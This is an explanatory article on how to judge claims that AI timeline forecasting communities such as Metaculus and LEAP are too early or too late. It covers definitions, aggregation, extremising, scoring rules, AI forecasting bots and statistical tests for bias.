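# Judging Claims That Forecasting Communities Are Wrong About AI Timelines

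## What it means to say a forecasting community is wrong about a date

AI timeline forecasts estimate when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a stated level of ability. Most public interest is in artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that does intellectual work at least as well as skilled people do, although forecasters define it differently. Some estimates come from one person or a small research group, and others come from a forecasting community, in which hundreds or thousands of people answer the same question and an organiser combines their answers into one figure. Individual forecasters often object that this figure is too late or too early, and a reader with no model of AI progress has to decide whom to believe.

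Forecasts made in 2026 for AGI and similar milestones differed by decades. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which is made up of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and successful forecasters. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The panel's superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy on short-run questions in forecasting tournaments, had a median of 2047. In the second half of the year, the roughly 1,900 forecasters on the question at Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, put the first "general AI system" at November 2030. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that all the forecasters at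 the AI Futures Project, a small group that builds models of AI progress, now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. In August, the group's most bullish member had given that milestone only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

### How much of the gap is a gap in definitions

Forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and of LEAP's AGI many years later could both turn out true, because they describe different milestones. LEAP's AGI is a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job, at no more than five times the cost of equivalent human labour. Its date is the year in which more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree that such a system exists. By Lifland and colleagues' definition, a superhuman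 AI researcher exists roughly when a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI ones than keep the world's best human researchers and have no AI. This milestone covers only one occupation, and a company could reach it in secret, without selling the system or alerting the panel.

The same November post contains a second forecast that is harder to reconcile with LEAP. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, and better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, will arrive before 2028. This is a higher bar for ability than LEAP's. The median LEAP expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it does come by then, a 25% chance of its coming by 2039. Multiplying the two gives about 20% by 2039, a rough figure because the median answers to two questions need not belong to the same person. Lifland and colleagues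 therefore give a higher probability to a milestone that is if anything harder, with a deadline twelve years earlier. LEAP's panel vote and its requirement of commercial availability might explain a few of those years. Timing explains some more, because the survey closed on 11 May and the evidence that moved the AI Futures Project most came out in the autumn, but a real disagreement about the world remains.

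In the 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart and others, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) highlights this 69-year difference and adds that the framing of a question can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays fixed. It also reports that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Checking definitions is the easiest step in judging a dispute over dates, but it seldom settles the dispute.

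### What a date forecast contains

A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the date when a stated milestone is reached. The single year in the headline is usually the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks the milestone has a 50% chance of being reached. The middle half of the distribution lies between the quartiles, at 25% and 75%.

| Forecast | Milestone | 25% by | 50% by | 75% by |
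|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2039 | 2050 | 2065 |
| Metaculus, second half of 2026 | First general AI system | March 2028 | November 2030 | October 2036 |
| Metaculus, second half of 2026 | First "weakly general" AI system | September 2026 | September 2027 | November 2029 |

All three distributions have a longer tail on the late side. The quarter of probability just after the median covers more years than the quarter just before it, because a milestone can slip by decades but cannot arrive earlier than today. In February 2025, the community forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) still had 1.7% of its probability after 2199. In a distribution of this shape, the most likely single year (the mode) comes before the median, and people confuse the two. In *AI 2027*,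 Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described superhuman AI arriving in 2027, which was their most likely year. Their medians were somewhat later, as they had to explain in a note added months after publication.

LEAP's condition can also shift the median by several years. An expert who gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century, with a median of 2050 if it does, gives it only a 40% chance of arriving by 2050. Without the condition, that expert's median moves to the later 2050s.

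The community's forecast combines many people's forecasts, in LEAP's case by taking the median. This single number hides both how uncertain each expert is and how much the experts disagree. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, find that each of these accounts for about half of the variation in LEAP forecasts. When the median is 2050, few individual experts actually predict that year.

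Calling a forecast date "too high" is confusing, because a date that is too high in years is too low in its estimate of progress. It is clearer to call a forecast too slow if progress came sooner or went further than the forecaster expected, and too fast in the opposite case. One forecast in LEAP's spring survey was heading for "too slow" before the survey closed. It concerned the time horizon, a measure of AI ability from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the evaluators estimate how long a human expert needs for each of a set of software tasks, fit a curve to a model's successes and failures against those times, and read off the task length at which the model succeeds 50% (or 80%) of the time. The 80% record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4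 hours by the end of December. On 8 May, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The record had made more than four-fifths of the expected rise with over seven months left.

### How forecasts meet the facts

A forecast can be scored once its question is settled by its written criteria, or resolves. After enough questions have resolved, anyone can check whether a forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance happen, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration alone is a weak test, because a forecaster can pass it by giving the long-run average every time, which doesn't help anyone tell which events are more likely. Forecasting researchers therefore also use scores that reward confident forecasts when they turn out to be right.

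The best-known score for probability forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 70% chance that some model will pass a certain test by December. Reporting 70% scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if a model passes and 0.7² = 0.49 if none does, so the forecaster expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 90% scores 0.01 or 0.81, for an expected 0.25, and reporting 50% scores 0.25 either way. Forecasters therefore expect the best score when they report their actual belief, and any score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. The logarithmic score is another, and it penalizes confident mistakes far more heavily. A date forecast can be scored the same way once it is split into yes-or-no questions,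 such as whether the milestone will arrive before 2030.

None of this yet works on AGI itself, because no AGI question of this kind has resolved. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Shorter-run questions do resolve, but telling two good forecasters apart takes many of them. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters from Metaculus with a team of the ten best forecasting bots. The professionals led by an average of 0.26 points per question, but scores varied so much from question to question that chance would produce a lead at least that large over 90% of the time if the teams were equally good.

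### Four claims inside "the community is wrong"

People who say a forecasting community is wrong about when AGI will arrive may mean any of four things, and evidence for one may not support another.

Critics who say a forecasting community is wrong about a date most often mean that its median is too early or too late. The AI Futures Project disagrees with LEAP in this way. Evidence for such a claim can come from the community's record, if its medians on many resolved questions erred mostly in one direction, or from facts about the milestone that the community missed or underrated. A single milestone arriving before or after the median is very poor evidence, since half of all outcomes should fall on each side of even a perfectly placed median. For instance, The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a Metaculus median of January 2026 for weakly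 general AI. The question was still open after that month passed, so the median was too early, but this is only one miss.

A critic may instead accept the median but think the distribution is too narrow or too wide. The range between the quartiles should contain the outcome about half the time. If it does so less often, with misses on both sides, the distributions are too narrow, and if more often, they are too wide. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes a forecast made in January 2026 of the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year. It had a median of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The record then was about five hours. By early March, METR had measured a new model at around 12 hours, and Cotra already judged the forecast much too conservative. A forecaster with the same median but a range from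 10 to 80 hours would have had less to retract. One surprise isn't enough to tell whether the median was wrong or the spread was too small. That requires several surprises and a record of which side each fell on.

A critic can also object that a question's criteria measure the wrong thing. The critic then has to show that a system could meet the criteria without having the ability people care about, or have the ability without meeting the criteria. A forecasting record doesn't bear on this. According to The Decoder, Metaculus's question on weakly general AI requires a single system that can do the mathematics section of a college entrance exam from a picture, explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, and explain how it works. If developers have no reason to build one system that does all of this, the question could stay open for years after the underlying ability exists.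 Time horizons are also hard to measure. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes barely differ in difficulty for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. METR warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and the 95% confidence interval on that 12-hour result in Cotra's post ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, wider than the range Cotra had forecast. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also mentions the difficulty of measurement. Sometimes the error is in how the answers are reported. According to *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the LEAP team asked what percentage of panellists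 in 2030 would choose "rapid" progress, then treated the answers as the probability of rapid progress. The team has since corrected the wording of its document and maintains that the main findings stand.

Doubts about measurement can also drive the dates people forecast. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that a person may expect benchmark scores to climb quickly and still hold long timelines, because they think benchmarks are a poor proxy for human-level AI. Showing that scores are climbing quickly would not refute this person's forecast, since they already expected it.

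Finally, the community may react to news at the wrong speed. Supporting this claim requires forecasts from before and after an identifiable piece of news, and an argument about how far the news should have moved them. Movement alone is weak evidence. Metaculus's median for weakly general AI was 2050 in early 2020 and later fell to January 2026, according to The Decoder. On Metaculus's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), it was February 2027 by June 2025 and has since moved to September 2027. The long fall may mean the community caught up too slowly, or new evidence may have justified it. The later drift may be a correction for having gone too far, but the median for a milestone that has not happened also tends to move later simply because the early dates pass.

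Whichever of the four claims a critic makes, its weight depends on two questions. The first is whether the community's forecasts err in a known direction. If they do, anyone can correct for it by shifting the dates, without trusting the critic in particular. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, argues from eighteen months of forecasts for a bias of this kind, towards "too slow". The second question is whether the critic knows something the community does not. A critic can be right about the community's bias and have nothing more to add, or can know a decisive fact that an otherwise unbiased community has missed.

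## How a community forecast is made and where error enters

How the organiser collects and combines a community's forecasts partly determines whether they err in a known direction. Metaculus lets anyone forecast and, as its *Less Noise, More Truth* explains, encourages forecasters to share their reasoning in comments and refine their forecasts over time. They enter a probability on a yes-or-no question and a probability distribution on a date question. The Forecasting Research Institute selects LEAP's panellists and surveys them in waves, so all the answers in a wave date from the same few weeks.

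Metaculus combines members' entries into a Community Prediction. For yes-or-no questions, this is the median of the members' probabilities, with recent entries weighted more heavily. For questions about numbers and dates, Metaculus averages the members' whole distributions. If half the members are sure an event will happen in the 2020s and half are sure it will happen in the 2050s, the published curve has two humps. The range between its quartiles therefore includes disagreement among members as well as each member's own uncertainty. LEAP's quartiles are the median expert's answers and leave out most of the disagreement, so the two ranges in the table above measure different things.

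Metaculus has also computed a second aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction. It gives more weight to members with good records and then pushes the result away from 50%, a step called extremising. The overall gain in accuracy has been small. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* reports an average Brier score of 0.122 for the Metaculus Prediction and 0.127 for the Community Prediction across all questions.

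### Why averages of partly informed people are too timid

Making a crowd's forecast more confident, by moving it closer to 0% or 100%, can improve it. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) explain why in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*. Their first reason is that probabilities stop at 0 and 1. If the best estimate is 99%, a forecaster can err upwards by at most one point but downwards by up to 99, so random errors pull the mean towards 50%. The median avoids this because it depends only on how many people err in each direction.

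The second reason affects the median too. Forecasters who know they lack some of the relevant information sensibly move their forecasts towards 50%. The group has more information than any one member, but each member has adjusted as if forecasting alone. If everyone says 60% and each relies on different evidence, a person who had seen all of it could be much more confident.

Baron and colleagues correct for both effects with one formula, which replaces the combined probability p with

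t(p) = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ).

When a is 1, the forecast stays the same, and when a is larger, the forecast moves away from 50%. With a = 2, for example, 70% becomes 84%. They tested this on forecasts of international events from the first year of a tournament with 1,973 participants, and looked for the value of a that gave the best Brier score on 80 two-outcome questions.

| Forecasts combined | Best value of a | Brier score before | Brier score after |
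|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts, mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| Self-rated experts, median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Non-experts, mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Non-experts, median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

Medians needed a smaller push than means, and experts' forecasts a smaller push than non-experts', as expected from the two reasons. The improvements are somewhat overstated, since Baron and colleagues chose *a* using the same questions they scored. But Satopää, Baron and colleagues also found that a formula with one adjustable parameter beat several widely used methods on 69 geopolitical events, with over 1,300 forecasters (*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, 2014).

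### Separate evidence and shared evidence

How far to push a combined forecast toward 0 or 1 depends on how much of the forecasters' evidence overlaps. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) illustrates this with a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one at random and tosses it, and it lands heads. A two-headed coin always lands heads and a fair coin does so half the time, so the chance that the coin is two-headed rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Suppose two forecasters both report 2/3. The combined forecast should stay at 2/3 if they watched the same toss, but rise to 4/5 if they watched different tosses of the same coin.

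The gap widens with more people. Suppose five forecasters are estimating the probability that any AI model will pass a certain test by December. All start at 50%, and each then finds a different piece of evidence, such as news of a training run or unpublished scores, that is twice as likely if a model will pass as if none will. Each piece alone moves the odds from 1:1 to 2:1, so all five enter 67%, which is also the mean and the median. But if the five pieces are independent, together they multiply the odds by 2⁵, giving 32:1, or 97%. Extremising the 67% with a = 5 also gives 97%.

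Suppose instead that all five forecasters have read the same chart of time horizons. They enter the same five numbers, and the community forecast is again 67%, but this time it is correct. Extremising it to 97% would make it much too confident, because in a third of cases with this evidence, no model passes. The expected Brier score would be 0.31, compared with 0.22 for leaving the forecast alone and 0.25 for forecasting 50%.

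Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar advise plain averaging for forecasters who work closely together, and moving the average further from 50% for those who study separate sources. The entries alone don't show which case applies. Public AI forecasters are probably closer to the first group, since many read the same benchmark results and one another's posts.

Metaculus's results on its own AI questions are another reason for caution. In an early analysis, Metaculus compared its two aggregates on 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 questions about numbers or dates, the type that includes timeline forecasts. The Metaculus Prediction did better on the yes-or-no questions, with a Brier score of 0.182 against 0.207. It did slightly worse on the number and date questions, with 0.103 against 0.096 on a score that averages the Brier score over every possible threshold. A member of the Metaculus team explained that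 the community had been overconfident on the questions it got most wrong, and that extremising had made this worse.

*Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* notes that extremising should push a forecast away from the probability forecasters started with, which need not be 50%. Suppose two people began with a 10% chance of AGI before 2032, and separate pieces of evidence moved each of them to 40%. Each piece multiplied the odds by six, so together they take the odds from 1:9 to 4:1, or 80%. The formula above, with a = 2, would wrongly lower the 40% to 31%, because it pushes away from 50%.

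Satopää and Ungar (2015) show that averages of numerical forecasts, such as dates, also stay too close to the starting point. If LEAP's experts had all started at 2070 and each had moved to 2050 on different evidence, the pooled evidence would support a date before 2050, and the median would be too late. If they had started at 2035, the median would be too early. So even when a community's median has moved too little, one can't tell whether it is too early or too late without knowing where its members started.

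### Which way the other faults push a date

Forecasts that people don't update can make the community forecast too early or too late. Metaculus's question about the first general AI system, written by Barnett (2020), has been open for over six years. An old forecast is too late if progress since then has been faster than the forecaster expected. It can also be too early if it still puts probability on dates that have passed. In February 2025 the Metaculus distribution had a quarter of its probability before 10 October 2026. Anyone who entered that distribution and never updated it is now too early in this respect, because AGI did not arrive by then. Recency weighting reduces both problems but gives the most influence to whoever updated last. The group of forecasters also changes. The question had 1,499 forecasters in February 2025 and about 1,800 by October 2025, so part of the movement in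 its median may come from newcomers.

When members copy the visible median, they preserve any error already in it. Metaculus hides the Community Prediction for a while after a question opens, then shows it to everyone. Because the community's forecast is usually good, a member who re-enters it whenever it moves gets a respectable score without adding any information. Suppose a piece of news should bring the date forward from 2035 to 2030. If half the members work this out and half copy the old number, the published date moves only part of the way and is still too late. After news that should push the date back, copying leaves it too early. Economists find that consensus forecasts are similarly slow to adjust. Copying also makes members appear to agree more than they do.

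The people who forecast AGI are volunteers, not a random sample of well-informed people. Metaculus says that individual biases balance out only if the whole group is not biased in the same way. It describes its community as often inspired by altruistic causes, and lists AI among its main topics. One of its founders, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which works on the safety of powerful technologies. Such a site probably attracts people who expect AI to matter soon, which would push its dates earlier. They may also know more about AI than other people, so the earlier dates aren't necessarily too early.

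Weak rewards are a bigger problem for AGI than for most topics. The general AI question closes on 24 December 2199, and a member who expects AGI in 2100 will not live to see the score. This gives people little reason to research the question or keep their forecasts up to date. It can also make the community forecast too early, because someone who cares only about points earned in the next ten years gains nothing if AGI comes later. That person does best by forecasting as if AGI were certain to arrive within ten years, although probably few members are so calculating.

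The resolution criteria for Metaculus's general AI question push the forecast later. According to a prediction market that mirrors the question, a single unified system has to meet every condition, including a two-hour adversarial Turing test that can include images and audio. The conditions also cover robotics, since the system must be able to assemble a scale model car from written instructions when connected to suitable hardware. The milestone is reached only when the last of these abilities arrives. If four abilities each had an independent 50% chance of arriving by 2030, the chance of having all four would be about 6%. In reality the abilities are related, so the chance is higher, but it can't exceed the chance for the hardest one. Anyone who reads the Metaculus date as a forecast of AI that can do intellectual work will therefore get a date that is too late, perhaps by years if robotics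 lags. Members who answer the title without studying the conditions pull the forecast earlier.

### Scoring forecasts before the answer is known

Reciprocal scoring is one way to reward forecasts without waiting for the event. The organiser splits the forecasters into groups and rewards each person for predicting another group's median. The organiser can give the rewards within weeks, even on a question about 2100. If the other group is careful and has the same evidence, a forecaster's best guess at its median is usually their own best estimate of the truth, so the reward encourages them to do the research.

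Reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting another group's forecast, fails when someone knows something the others do not. A forecaster who has unpublished results that point to AGI in 2031, but expects the other group to say 2050, scores best by entering a date near 2050. The method thus discourages people from using the separate evidence that makes a crowd more accurate than its members. It also does not correct a bias that all the groups share, and it pulls dates towards the conventional view.

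The LEAP error mentioned earlier arose from a related method. Panellists read three scenarios for 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress, and predicted what share of the panel would later choose each as the best match. The average prediction for rapid progress was 23%, which the report on the first survey presented as a probability. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a forum post from November 2025, pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability.

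Two experts could forecast the same vote share even if one thinks rapid progress is twice as likely as the other does. The first might give rapid progress a 20% chance, and expect 80% of the panel to vote for it if it happens and 10% if it does not. The average of these shares, weighted by their chances, is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10% = 24%. The second might give rapid progress a 10% chance but expect the panel to judge less accurately, with shares of 60% and 20%, which also give a weighted average of 24%. LEAP scores these answers by squared error, so the best answer for both experts is the average, 24%. This vote share is higher than either expert's probability, so reading it as a probability makes both seem to think rapid progress is more likely than they do.

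The forum post also compares the question to asking what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain volcano has erupted. All of them will know whether it has, so the post argues that someone who thinks an eruption 51% likely should answer 100%. But if answers are scored by squared error, the best answer is 51%, the same as the probability. Asking about a future panel therefore works when the panel will agree on the facts, but not when it is likely to split, as it may well do over which of three long scenarios fits best.

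One of the report's authors replied that the team was relying on "intersubjective resolution", in which a group's later judgement settles the question, and that this made it possible to reward accuracy. The corrected wording, in place by 2 December 2025, is that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. This describes the question correctly, but it doesn't correct the answers of anyone who misread the question, as at least one respondent has admitted doing. LEAP's AGI date also depends on a future panel vote. Panellists forecast a year for that question, so the same confusion doesn't arise, but if they expect the panel to be slow to recognise AGI, the year they forecast will be later than the year they expect AGI to arrive.

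### AI forecasters and the market price

Many forecasters in 2026 are AI systems, which makes copying a larger concern. In July the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI models had likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench, its forecasting benchmark. Half of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and half from data series such as share prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that the institute could not statistically separate the leading AI system, Cassi, from the superforecasters, and considered the results more consistent with parity than with a clear AI lead.

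Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the comparison is unfair. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has an interest in the answer, but its description of the test is accurate. The human scores come from a single round in July 2024, in which superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated. They normally discuss questions in teams and revise their forecasts. Good Judgment also suspects that the AI systems rely on market prices. For market questions, ForecastBench shows entrants the price from ten days before their forecasts are due, and the forecasts of one model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

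Dominus calculated that an entrant who copied the price it was shown would score about 71 on the benchmark's index, where always answering 50% scores 50. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so they would have done better to copy it exactly. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none demonstrably beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest, but the superforecasters had also seen the price, so their forecast was not independent of it either. Dominus adds that a forecast close to the price does not prove that the system copied it.

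Metaculus avoided part of this problem in its January to April 2026 tournament by hiding its professional forecasters' answers from the bots. On 99 shared questions, the team of ten bots finished 1.25 points per question behind the ten professionals (95% confidence interval from 4.87 behind to 2.37 ahead). In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had been 20 points behind. Good Judgment's remark that the professionals lead "by a large margin" in all of these contests is therefore out of date. By the summer, the gap was down to the 0.26 points mentioned earlier. In the January to April tournament, though, nine of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot.

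Adding bots to a team helped only up to a point. The top bot alone was 4.5 points behind the professionals. Teams of two to ten bots were about 2 points behind, but larger teams did clearly worse. Metaculus attributes this to the lower skill of the added bots. Another reason may be that many bots use the same few language models and news services, so an extra bot adds little new evidence.

All of these tests used questions that resolve far sooner than questions about AGI timelines, so they provide little evidence of how well AI systems forecast AGI. They also show how easily a forecast can be counted twice. An AI system that looks up the Metaculus median and answers "2031" may only be repeating the community's view. If community members then consult that system before updating their forecasts, agreement grows without any new evidence. When a website, a market and several AI systems all give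 similar dates, a reader can't treat the agreement as confirmation without knowing which forecasts were made with access to the others.

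## How to test whether forecasts run too early or too late

Testing a community for bias requires a set of questions and their outcomes, not a single miss. The test is simple for questions with numeric answers, but questions about dates need a different test because many of them are still open at the time of the test.

### Numeric questions

A forecaster might give a probability distribution for the best score any model will reach on a benchmark (a standard test for AI systems) by December. Once the true value is known, an analyst calculates how much probability the forecast put below it. If the forecaster gave an 80% chance to a score below 60, and the best score turns out to be 60, the result is 0.8. Statisticians call this number the probability integral transform, which is the forecast's cumulative distribution evaluated at the true value.

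The analyst records where each true value falls in its forecast distribution, as a number from 0 to 1. If the forecasts are calibrated, these numbers spread evenly, with a tenth of them below 0.1, a fifth below 0.2, and so on. When a higher true value means faster progress, a cluster near 1 shows that the forecasts were too slow. When a lower true value means faster progress, as with perplexity (a measure of how badly a language model predicts text), the analyst subtracts the number from 1 before pooling it with the rest.

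Bias is easy to confuse with overconfidence, which piles up results at both ends. The table shows invented results for 40 questions.

| Forecasts | 0–0.25 | 0.25–0.5 | 0.5–0.75 | 0.75–1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.50 |
| Too slow | 3 | 6 | 11 | 20 | 0.68 |
| Too fast | 20 | 11 | 6 | 3 | 0.33 |
| Overconfident | 17 | 3 | 3 | 17 | 0.50 |
| Too wide | 3 | 17 | 17 | 3 | 0.50 |

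The average measures bias, since overconfidence alone leaves it at 0.5. With 40 independent questions, its standard error is about 0.05, so an average of 0.53 is weak evidence of bias and 0.65 is strong evidence. A critic who looks only at the surprises on one side can mistake overconfidence for bias. In the overconfident row, 17 results lie above the forecasts' 75% points, compared with 10 for a calibrated set. A critic who quoted only those 17 would conclude that the community was too slow.

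The results of a July 2021 analysis of the 259 AI questions then on Metaculus were close to the overconfident row. Sixteen numeric questions had resolved in a way that bore on the speed of progress. Eight came out faster than the forecast and eight slower, so there was no sign of bias. But only two of the 16 outcomes fell between the forecast's quartiles. Calibrated forecasts would have about eight there, and would do this badly about 0.2% of the time if the questions were independent. Both outcomes inside the range were counts of published papers, which tend to follow their trend. One of the large misses happened because bitcoin mining caused a jump in the price of graphics chips.

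An even spread doesn't rule out bias, because opposite biases can cancel. An analyst at Open Philanthropy, a funder that had commissioned a set of Metaculus questions, found an even spread overall, even though forecasters had underestimated how fast benchmark scores would rise and overestimated how fast computing power and publication counts would grow. Detecting such biases requires running the test separately on each kind of question.

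### Date questions that are still open

Suppose a community makes perfectly calibrated forecasts on 41 date questions. Each has a median five years away and a constant hazard, meaning that an event that has not yet happened is equally likely to happen in any given year. Someone checks the questions after one year. The chance that any one of them has resolved is

1 − 2^(−1/5) ≈ 12.9%,

so about 41 × 0.129 = 5.3 should have resolved. Every one of those will have resolved at least four years before its median. Each will also have beaten its 25% date, which was just over two years away. If the analyst runs the cumulative-distribution test on the resolved questions, every result lies between 0 and 0.13, which looks like an extreme bias towards "too slow". Yet the forecasts are perfect. The questions that will resolve late are among the 36 or so still open, and statisticians call such unfinished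 cases censored.

Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated 100,000 yes-or-no questions, each with a deadline, and a forecaster who knew the exact probability of every event. The forecaster appeared to have underestimated the probabilities at every check until all the deadlines had passed, when the apparent bias disappeared. It arises because a question such as "Will this happen before 2030?" can resolve as yes in 2026 but cannot resolve as no until 2030.

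A few questions whose deadlines haven't passed can distort a large record. Lehmann collected 2,018 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus in August 2024. Only 35 had deadlines after the collection date, but including them raised the frequency of "yes" outcomes, for the same forecasts, by 1.47 percentage points. Metaculus corrects for this in its public track record, but people who compile their own lists often don't. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) found the question "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" in a test set of questions that had resolved by January 2024. A question like that must have resolved as yes, because a "no" couldn't be known until 2036. Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping only questions for which every possible answer could be known by the time of the check.

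That rule would exclude most date questions, but an analyst can keep them if each forecast gives a full distribution over dates. The analyst takes the probability that each forecast gave to resolution by the day of the check, adds these probabilities across all the questions, including open ones, and compares the sum with the number that have resolved. In the example above, the sum is 5.3. If the questions are independent, calibrated forecasts will produce between 2 and 10 resolutions about 96% of the time. Fifteen resolutions would suggest that the forecasts were too late, and none would suggest that they were too early. Medical statisticians test survival predictions in the same way. As *Conformalized Survival Distributions* (2024) explains, they group patients by predicted risk and compare the expected number of events in each group with the observed rate.

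The July 2021 analysis also included 41 date questions. Taken together, they give slight evidence that Metaculus's forecasts were too early. The seven that had resolved would, on their own, look like strong evidence that the forecasts were too late, because six resolved before the median date and five of those before the 25% date.

| Forecast chance of resolving by the check | Questions | Expected to resolve | Resolved |
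|---|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | 30 | 0–7.5 | 3 |
| 25–50% | 4 | 1–2 | 1 |
| 50–75% | 2 | 1–1.5 | 1 |
| At least 75% | 5 | 3.75–5 | 2 |
| All | 41 | 5.75–16 | 7 |

The expected numbers are ranges because the analysis recorded only the quartiles of each forecast. For the 11 questions with at least a 25% chance, using the middle of each band gives about seven expected resolutions, and four actually resolved. Three of the other 30 questions also resolved. The expected number for those 30 is unknown, but if their average chance was 10%, the total expected was about ten, compared with seven actual resolutions. So somewhat fewer questions had resolved than the community expected, and if its forecasts were biased, they ran too early.

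Even that is weak evidence. According to comments on the site, one of the open questions with a probability above 75% should arguably have resolved already. Metaculus also had a backlog. A person who had written many of its AI questions planned to settle up to 40 overdue ones within weeks, but had not done so 18 months later. Counting unsettled questions as events that didn't happen will make the forecasts look too early.

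Sorting questions by how long they took to resolve recreates the illusion. According to *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026), the quick group will include events that came sooner than expected, and the slow group will include events that came later. To compare short-range with long-range forecasts, the analyst should sort by something known when the forecast was made, such as its median.

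### Ten benchmarks in one fast year

Suppose a community forecasts scores on ten benchmarks, and all ten come out above its medians. If the questions were independent, all ten would land on the same side by chance only once in 512 times. But a better training method, or a larger investment in computing power, lifts many scores at once, so all ten misses may have the same cause.

A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent questions that N related ones are worth:

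N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between any two of them. Epoch AI ranked AI models by their scores on 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation between rankings of 0.73. The figure was nearly as high for benchmarks in different subjects, such as mathematics and coding (0.68), as for those in the same subject (0.79). With ρ = 0.73, ten questions are worth 1.3 independent ones. These are correlations between scores, though, and the test depends on correlations between forecast errors, which may be lower because forecasters already expect models to improve across the board. With ρ = 0.5, the ten are worth 1.8.

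Adding more questions from the same year barely helps. As N grows, the formula approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ, so at ρ = 0.5 a thousand benchmarks would count for no more than two independent ones. *What a Shorter Contest Really Costs* (2026) applies the same limit to the number of games in an esports match.

More forecasters don't help either, since they all face the same outcomes. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, simulated perfectly calibrated experts and gave them a calibration test that should wrongly fail 5% of them. When the questions shared a common driver, the test failed up to 68%. Calleo also points out that when all the outcomes lean one way, a single set of outcomes isn't enough to fully distinguish a biased expert from an unbiased one caught out by a surprise that affected every question. Economists had a similar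 problem with professional price forecasts. Most earlier studies had concluded that these forecasts were not rational. Keane and Runkle (1990), in *Testing the Rationality of Price Forecasts*, reached the opposite conclusion, partly because they allowed for forecasters making the same errors at the same time.

The yes-or-no questions in the July 2021 analysis show how much correlation between outcomes can matter. The 41 questions took the form "Will this development occur by this date?", and most had only a few months to run. The median forecasts implied that about 17.5 of the developments would occur, and 11 did. If the forecasts were calibrated and the outcomes independent, 11 or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time, so Metaculus seems to have expected developments too early. With a correlation of just 0.1 between outcomes, that chance would rise to roughly one in six.

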